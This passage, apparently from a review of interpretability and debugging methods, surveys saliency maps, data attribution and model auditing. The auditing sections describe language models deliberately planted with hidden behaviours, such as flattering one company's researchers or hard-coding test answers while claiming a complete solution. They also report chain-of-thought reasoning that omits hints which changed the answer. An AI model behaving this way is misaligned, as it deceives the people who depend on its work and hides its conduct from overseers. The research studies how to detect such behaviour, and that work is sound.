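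The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. With the tag on hand X-rays, the cause-for-concern score was between 0.35 and 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75. On the researchers' scale, 0.35 means weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps of ordinary images did look different from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. They are probably right, since two normal models trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps, and a difference doesn't help an engineer if it doesn't indicate what is wrong. But their tables don't compare two normal models, which would show how much of the difference came from the fault.

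They also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. A person collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for those images from its activations for other images. The classifier defines a direction, and TCAV measures how the score for a class changes as the activations move along it. When the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, TCAV detected the dependence and raised no false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, a statistical test did not distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones.

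TCAV therefore requires somebody to think of the tag first. A related method, ACE, is designed to avoid this by cutting images into segments and treating them as candidate concepts. In a small trial, ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Data attribution had the same limitation. When the researchers gave influence functions a tagged test image, the training images with the most influence on a faulty model were more likely to have tags too. This could help an engineer only if she happened to choose a tagged image and noticed the tags on the training images. A common check on such rankings is the share of top training images that belong to the same class as the test image. The faulty models did better on this check than the normal ones, presumably because images in the class shared the tag, so the check could make an engineer more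 confident in a faulty model.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

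| | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

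The table does show a small benefit from explanations. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. The researchers mark the faulty model's ratings under all three explanation methods as significantly different from its ratings under predictions alone. Explanations seem to have made people warier. The third method, influential training images, was less useful because people who saw them gave both models a 3. Still, a team that gives a faulty model a middling rating has not found the fault, and may well release the model.

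An earlier experiment produced a similar mixture. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These were the medians for three of the models:

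| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but most did so because they could see that it named the wrong breed. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model with scrambled weights and a model tested on unfamiliar breeds. The maps would not have helped much with the wrong labels, because maps from a model trained on an image's correct label were similar to maps from a model trained on the wrong one (0.73 to 0.99).

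The maps mattered only for the background fault. Most testers said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, and two of the three median ratings were low. But the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the model anyway, so Adebayo and colleagues describe the testers as uncertain. Since everyone saw maps, the experiment can't show how much the maps lowered the ratings. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may rely less on predictions in tasks they know little about, where they cannot easily see that an answer is wrong.

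### Patterns a program can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations do contain information about unknown signals, even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 models on images in which one class has an added signal, and 100 on clean images.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and train a detector to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from.
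3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The images showed simple shapes, flat in one dataset and three-dimensional in the other. The signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture.

| | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
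|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the detector was almost always right about saliency maps, even when the image did not contain the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

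This answers part of the 2022 result by showing that a faulty model's explanations can differ consistently from a normal model's when the signal is absent, which the cause-for-concern measure could not establish. Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in that measure and its companions. Saliency maps made of random noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. On Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the random maps scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, as it should be for noise.

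The faults were unknown only in a limited sense, though, because each detector was trained on models that depended on a particular signal and tested on new models that depended on the same one. Someone must already know about a stripe to train 70 models to rely on it. It would be more impressive if a detector trained on squares and stripes could recognise a model that relied on noise. The experiments also used toy images and no human readers, so they don't change the findings about people. An engineer who learned from such a detector that her model was probably faulty would still have to find out what the fault was.

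### Faults that people did find

The best result for discovery comes from an agent trained to play the video game Space Invaders. Olson and colleagues (2021) had hidden the pixels that show the position of the agent's ship. They gave people with no expertise in machine learning *counterfactual states*, which are game screens that a generative network has changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. According to Rachum and colleagues, the share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

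Three things may have made this flaw easier to find than a tag on an X-ray. The researchers had asked people to look for a flaw. The flaw concerned something every player knows is important, so people had a clear idea of what the agent should be watching. And a counterfactual state shows a specific change that would lead to a different action, while a saliency map only shows where to look. If the changes never depend on the ship's position, a viewer may suspect that the agent doesn't see the ship.

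The success depends on the altered screens being accurate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the method of Olson and colleagues removed the main character from the screen. A viewer could easily blame the agent for a fault in the picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, developed a replacement that kept the character in that example, and report that it worked best when people had to work out which strategies different agents were following. Recognising a strategy is not the same as finding a flaw, but it is plausibly a step towards it. Rachum and colleagues mention another system, ASQ-IT, which let users ask more questions by searching for moments in an agent's play, and helped them identify faulty behaviour.

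Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied something closer to ordinary engineering work. They first interviewed 18 practitioners about how they look for faults in image classifiers. None of the practitioners used the automatic debugging methods that researchers had published. The practitioners tended to guess from a single image, and most did not check the guess.

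Balayn and colleagues then built a tool that combined many kinds of explanation, and watched 18 practitioners each spend an hour using it to examine a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted several faults. For instance, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the classifier had learned to rely on the cactus. Participants got one point for identifying a fault and suggesting a sensible correction, and half a point for identifying a fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the best was 7. But after the free exploration, the researchers also raised four specific failures with every participant, so the scores include both faults that participants found themselves and faults they diagnosed when asked. The study had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

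The study is more informative about how people miss faults. Participants usually began with the table of the classifier's mistakes and tried to explain them, and seldom thought to check its correct answers. The classifier recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, which caused no errors because the test pictures also had water in them. Participants did not think to look for such faults unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across one while investigating something else. One participant decided from a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to support this, and stopped looking for anything else.

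A list of the features that the classifier used for each species across the whole dataset helped some participants. Five people combined the list with what they knew about birds and quickly noticed that "cactus" and "water" did not belong on it. The list is expensive to produce because crowd workers had to name the features by annotating saliency maps. It summarised many examples in advance, as did the groups of maps that revealed the source tag on the horse images and the list of words that helped people change BERT's predictions on hotel reviews.

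### Starting from the errors

An engineer can also look for faults without using explanations, by searching for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. In the invented knee X-ray example, the model's 100 mistakes were 50 healthy knees with a tag and 50 arthritic knees without one. If she put those images side by side, she might well see the tag. If the hospital recorded which images had tags, she could compare the error rates.

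When there is no such record, a program can propose groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained on pictures and their captions to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar images on which the model makes the same kind of mistake, and finds a phrase that describes each cluster. In a test on 1,235 groups known to be difficult for a model, Domino correctly identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

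Here too, people have to interpret what the program finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images proposed by two such programs. People were somewhat better at forming correct ideas about where the model failed with these groups than with a simple baseline, but they still had trouble working out what the images in a group had in common. There seems to be no experiment comparing engineers given error groups with engineers given saliency maps, using the same model and the same amount of time, so we don't know which method helps engineers find more unsuspected faults.

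A carefully chosen test set can reveal faults in a medical-imaging model. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect hip fractures in X-rays. On ordinary test images it scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then assembled a test set in which fractures were equally common across types of patient, scanners and hospital procedures, and the score fell to 0.52. The model had been relying on those differences and could tell almost nothing from the bone. A scanner tends to affect the whole image rather than one spot, so a saliency map might not have revealed its influence. The researchers could detect it because the hospital's records included the scanner.

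Searching for a model's errors fails when it makes none on the available data. Adebayo and colleagues describe adding the tag to the X-rays of every child before puberty. A model that reads the tag makes no mistakes on test images from the same source, so there are none to group. The merganser in the water is the same kind of fault. Explanations have an advantage here, because a saliency map or a list of features can look wrong even when the model's answer is right.

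*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the search for unusual groups of explanations to four medical datasets of images and heart recordings. The researchers planted some of the artefacts, and others were already in the data. The method proposes suspicious groups and helps to label the affected examples, which reduces the work for medical experts. An expert still has to decide whether a feature is an artefact or a sign of disease, and artefacts are harder to recognise in a scan than in a photograph of a bird.

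## Finding out why a language model behaves as it does

Someone who wants to know why a language model did something can ask it, which isn't possible with a classifier of X-rays. She can also reword the prompt and see what changes. Both methods take little effort and neither requires access to the model's internals, so a tool that reads the activations is worth having only if an investigator learns more with it than by asking and rewording. In three large experiments published in 2026, investigators usually didn't learn more with such tools.

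### The model's own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, but Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can leave out what influenced the answer. They biased the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer and attributing it to an expert. The suggestions changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

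Later researchers turned this into a standard counterfactual test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the survey of explanation methods) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights on the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model, but even the highest-scoring model failed to mention the hint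 about one time in ten.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Three ways of deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text a person reads. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but about 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. That may be true, but a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, so it would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

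Models that reason at length seem to acknowledge what influenced their answers more often than ordinary chat models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), seven ordinary models rarely mentioned the cue that had swayed them. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, though how often varied widely between cues. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

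An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model predicted how another would classify tabular data, with and without the other model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the models' explanations gave no benefit.

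One of their cases shows that a model's stated reason can be wrong even when nobody has planted a hint. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and, in its reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. They sampled 30 responses because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness for treating a single run as decisive.

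A model might still have information about itself that an outsider can't observe. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Earlier studies of whether models have such information found conflicting results, and more training might reveal an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. For now, it is safest to treat a model's explanation of its behaviour as a hypothesis that someone can test by editing the prompt.

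### Searching for planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on models that do not admit to what they do. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. One behaviour was to give researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another was to hard-code the answers to a programming problem's tests and present the result as a complete solution. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations.

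The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model run as an agent, which means it worked through the task by itself. The researchers told it that the target had a hidden behaviour but not which one. It could always chat with the target and set the target's general instructions, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess described the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each tool.

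| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues plain text instead of answering a user | about 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The agent starts the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
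| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: pushing the activations in a direction linked with honest replies | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, and all three need the helper. Text completion by itself did no better than chat.

The white-box tools did worse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict from a middle layer, gave little benefit on any type of model. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the easiest set of models, which had learned from documents and resisted questioning least, the average success rate across all five white-box tools was 46.9%, up from 40.2% without them. On the models that resisted most,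 white-box tools lowered success by almost four percentage points.

There were exceptions. One planted behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the same model, and the two best black-box tools in 15.

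Some of the tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for this.

*The agent underused good tools.* It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could start the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper made such a difference because it produced varied inputs without relying on the agent to come up with them.

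*Noisy tools distracted the agents.* Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries were better at detecting deference to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone) but worse at detecting a strong concern for animal welfare (37 compared with 60). Honesty steering was more harmful because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

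*Finding evidence of a behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is.* On the models that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label is very close to the answer, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also missed the behaviour when it had black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

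People made the same kinds of mistake with saliency maps, so the problem is not limited to Claude Haiku 4.5, though a stronger agent might use the tools better. The 58.0% figure also needs some care because results varied between models. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these groups a future model with a real hidden fault would resemble.

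### When the model explains itself truthfully, and when it doesn't

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled what models said about themselves, because a white-box tool can otherwise get credit for finding something that simply asking the model would have revealed. Each of the 720 models, all versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B, reads a description with ten fields (such as a car's year, brand, colour and horsepower) and answers yes or no. The answer follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models were trained to give their true rule as the reason, a third were trained to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain their answers.

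The test has four steps:

1. Show an investigator ten descriptions with the model's answers.
2. Add the output of one tool for the same ten descriptions.
3. Have the investigator, here GPT-5.1, write down the rule it thinks the model follows.
4. Have another model apply that rule to 90 new descriptions, and count how often the result matches the original model's answer.

To get an explanation, the researchers put "because" after the model's yes or no and let it continue. These are the accuracies on new descriptions:

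| The investigator had ten examples and... | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
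| circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked better than using any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or had never learned to give any, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools made almost no difference. False explanations did limited damage because the investigator could check them against the ten examples.

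The middle column shows that a true explanation works better than an internal tool. But the investigators with tools did not see the model's explanation, so we can't conclude that a tool adds nothing to a true explanation.

The gains from gradients are also less impressive when compared with those of a simple program that uses no language model. The program searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as the plain gradient. It has an unfair advantage, since it was built to look for trees and the rule is a tree. But an engineer with a good idea of the rule's form could have the same advantage without needing the language model's weights.

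Gradients were much better at showing which fields mattered than the accuracy figures suggest. For models with no training in explanation, relevance patching improved the investigator's score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points, but its accuracy in predicting the answers rose by only 4.7 points. Naming a field such as horsepower isn't enough to predict the answers, because the investigator must also work out where the threshold lies and how the fields combine. When the rule had four fields, every method was between 57% and 61% accurate.

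Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed by scoring each field with each tool and calculating what the scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether the field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens it accounted for 2%, while 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens detected that the text was about colour, for example, whether or not colour affected the decision. The SAE's scores separated fields in the rule from the rest no better than chance.

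But some of the failure may come from the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 80 of the models that had no training in explanation and found that learning to answer only yes or no had damaged them. They scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on chat quality, and a model like this may give no reason when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 on the same rules by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help an investigator find its rule. This is a correlation, but it is a good reason not to dismiss the logit lens because of its results on the original models.

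### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let D be the examples that the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's yes or no to it. Write Acc*(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses D and V, and Acc*(D, V, W) for the best that also uses W. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

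The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer, given the examples, the explanation and the new input. A tool can improve the best possible predictions only to the extent that it provides information that the examples and the explanation do not.

The left side holds because a perfect predictor can ignore a useless tool. For the right side, suppose the examples and the explanation make "yes" 60% likely, so the best guess is "yes" and it is right 60% of the time. If the tool's output raises the probability to 70%, the guess is right 70% of the time. Here the gain in accuracy equals the change in the probability, and it can never be larger. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the probability can move, on average, for a given amount of information.

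A tool that reveals no new information adds nothing, and one that reveals 0.005 nats, for example, can add at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. The nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

The limit applies to a perfect reader, who has already extracted everything from the examples and the explanation. Real investigators have not, so a tool that only repeats what is in the examples might still help by making it easier to see. They can also fail to use new information, as the agent in AuditBench did with a feature about programming tests. The formula is most useful as a warning about experiments. If the investigators without the tool never asked the model to explain itself, their side of the comparison lacks V, and the tool may get credit for information they could have got with one question.

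### Why Gemma misread a function

Planted behaviours and decision trees have known answers, which makes them convenient, but the faults that engineers meet are mostly accidental. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to study those. It works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of real prompts, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
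3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, even though it often traced each operation correctly before summarizing.

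The agent suspected the names. Programmers normally use "max" for the largest value a function can return, but here it is only a multiplier. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses. It also tried other edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 87% |
| Names changed to a, b | 3% |
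| Only max changed, to a | about 17% |
| Only min changed, to offset | about 7% |
| Names changed to multiplier, offset | about 10% |
| Names changed to range, offset | 20% |
| Names changed to upper, lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The pattern is convincing because the mistake is common only when both names suggest limits, it becomes rarer as the names become more neutral, and the rest of the script doesn't affect it. The agent was less careful about the last row. It considered whether Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug to seem helpful, and rejected the idea because 43% is still a lot of mistakes. But whatever the reason, asking about bugs halved the error rate.

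This explanation is more useful than most because a programmer can rename the parameters, and a developer could write new examples with misleading names to test or train Gemma. The investigation didn't require access to Gemma's weights, and a similar one costs about two dollars in fees for the model that runs it.

Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such edits to test tools that read a model's activations. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a claim such as "renaming the parameters to a and b would change how often this mistake occurs", and asked how likely the claim was to be true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by no more than 15. In some runs the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes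 an activation in ordinary English. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did a night of automatic attempts to improve the instructions.

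The tools did sometimes improve a prediction. In one case, Gemma explained a fragment of code wrongly because it had memorised the mistake, although the conversation made the surrounding text look like the cause. The autoencoder's descriptions correctly suggested memorisation, because they contained the same wrong idea at every point and nothing about the surrounding text. But in another case, the descriptions turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Gemma had to look up a streamer on the video site Twitch, and although the user had named nobody, it filled in the name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly discounted the default setting.

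The tools rarely showed what caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, and the autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection for only three of them. The descriptions often covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the predictor still had to guess that one led to the other. The logit lens failed similarly in Pando, because it showed what the text was about rather than what the decision depended on.

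All three tools read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, the only method that helped in Pando. They also barred the predictors from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. An engineer has no such restriction and should edit the prompt first if she can. The test provides little evidence about cases where no edit would settle the question.

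### Where internal tools have helped

The best-known success is the auditing game in Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams of researchers examined a model with a planted objective, without knowing what it was, and three found it. Karvonen and colleagues count this among the audits in which internal tools clearly helped. They also include AuditBench, which is questionable because SAEs helped little there. The teams' success in the 2025 game is weak evidence for internal tools in particular, because the auditors also had black-box methods, including two that Sheshadri and colleagues later used in AuditBench.

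Even so, reading activations should work better on planted behaviour, because narrow training leaves traces that have nothing to do with the prompt. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. The randomNum case offers no such concept to find, because the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt. The investigator needs to learn that those words caused the mistake.

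A method's usefulness can also depend on which behaviour was planted. Wang and colleagues trained medical models with one of three biases, towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An agent examined 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and a relative of the logit lens all improved the scores for the race bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the scores by 0.21.

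The agent's success without internal tools also varied, and it was highest on the models whose written reasoning most often stated the bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor could measure that frequency in advance only for a bias she already suspected. But the result fits Pando, where internal tools helped most when the model's own words revealed nothing.

AI companies now use such tools to examine models before release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describe using them to look for things the models do not put into words, such as awareness that a conversation is a test, or reasoning about how a grader will mark the answer. Tools that look inside a model would be most valuable in these cases, because editing a prompt may not reveal an unstated thought. But nobody knows the right answer in these cases,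 and Anthropic mostly hedges in the reports about how far to trust the tools. Tests with known answers can't completely solve this problem, but a tool that fails them deserves less trust when its findings can't be checked.

Some uses are closer to ordinary debugging. The researchers who developed the natural-language autoencoder used it on a model that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. It pointed to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. To check whether the tool had been necessary, Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its five best guesses. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty data among its first three guesses every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. With or without the tool, the next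 step would have been to search the training data for the mismatched pairs.

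## Choosing which training data to remove, relabel or collect

Engineers can search the training data for a problem they already suspect, such as English prompts with Russian answers. More often they know only that the model gets something wrong, and the examples responsible could be anywhere among thousands or millions. Data attribution ranks training examples by their estimated effect on the model's output, so that an engineer or a program can decide which ones to remove or relabel. In small experiments, these rankings are good at finding wrong labels. The estimates become less reliable as networks get larger, and researchers have done much less work on using them to decide what data to collect.

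### Tracing an error to training examples

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. With 10,000 examples, that means 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old technique from statistics that estimates the result without any retraining. The influence of a training example z on the model's loss at a test example z_test is

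influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's fitted numbers.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about one example. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all n training examples.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each fitted number changes. The ᵀ lays the test gradient on its side, so that the whole product is a single number.
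- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the training data hold θ firmly in place, the curvature is large and one example can move θ only a little.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which z pulls the model, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in θ, and the test gradient converts the change in θ into a change in the test loss. A positive result means giving z more weight would raise the test loss, so z is harmful. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in the test loss is −influence/n.

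A model that always predicts the mean of its training data is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the data are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, so the model predicts 20, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The gradient for the 60 is 20 − 60 = −40, and H is 1, so adding weight to the 60 raises the prediction at a rate of 40. Removing the 60 takes away a fifth of the total weight, so the estimated drop in the prediction is 40 / 5 = 8. The actual drop is 10, because the remaining values average 10.

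The same calculation works for the test loss. If the test example is 10, the loss starts at 50.

| Example removed | Prediction, estimated change | Prediction, true change | Test loss, estimated change | Test loss, true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 | −8 | −10 | −80 | −50 |
| One of the 10s | +2 | +2.5 | +20 | +28 |

One estimate is impossible, because a loss of 50 cannot fall by 80. The formula follows a straight line from the current model, and the 60 is too far from the other values for that to be accurate. But every estimate has the correct sign, and the 60 comes out as the harmful example, which is enough to decide what to inspect first.

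For this model, the estimated change in the prediction equals the true change multiplied by the share of the data that remains. Removing one example out of 1,000 therefore gives an error of only 0.1%. But if two thirds of the data is removed, the estimates for the removed examples add up to a third of the true change.

### Why the estimates get worse in deep networks

The formula assumes that the average training loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

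The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and engineers usually stop training before the model reaches the bottom of one. In some directions the loss is then flat, or even curves downwards. Zero curvature can't be inverted, and inverting a very small curvature gives an enormous predicted movement. Researchers deal with this by adding a small constant to the curvature, which keeps the answer finite but makes it the answer for a slightly different model. A retrained network may also settle in another valley for reasons unrelated to the missing example, such as a different random starting point.

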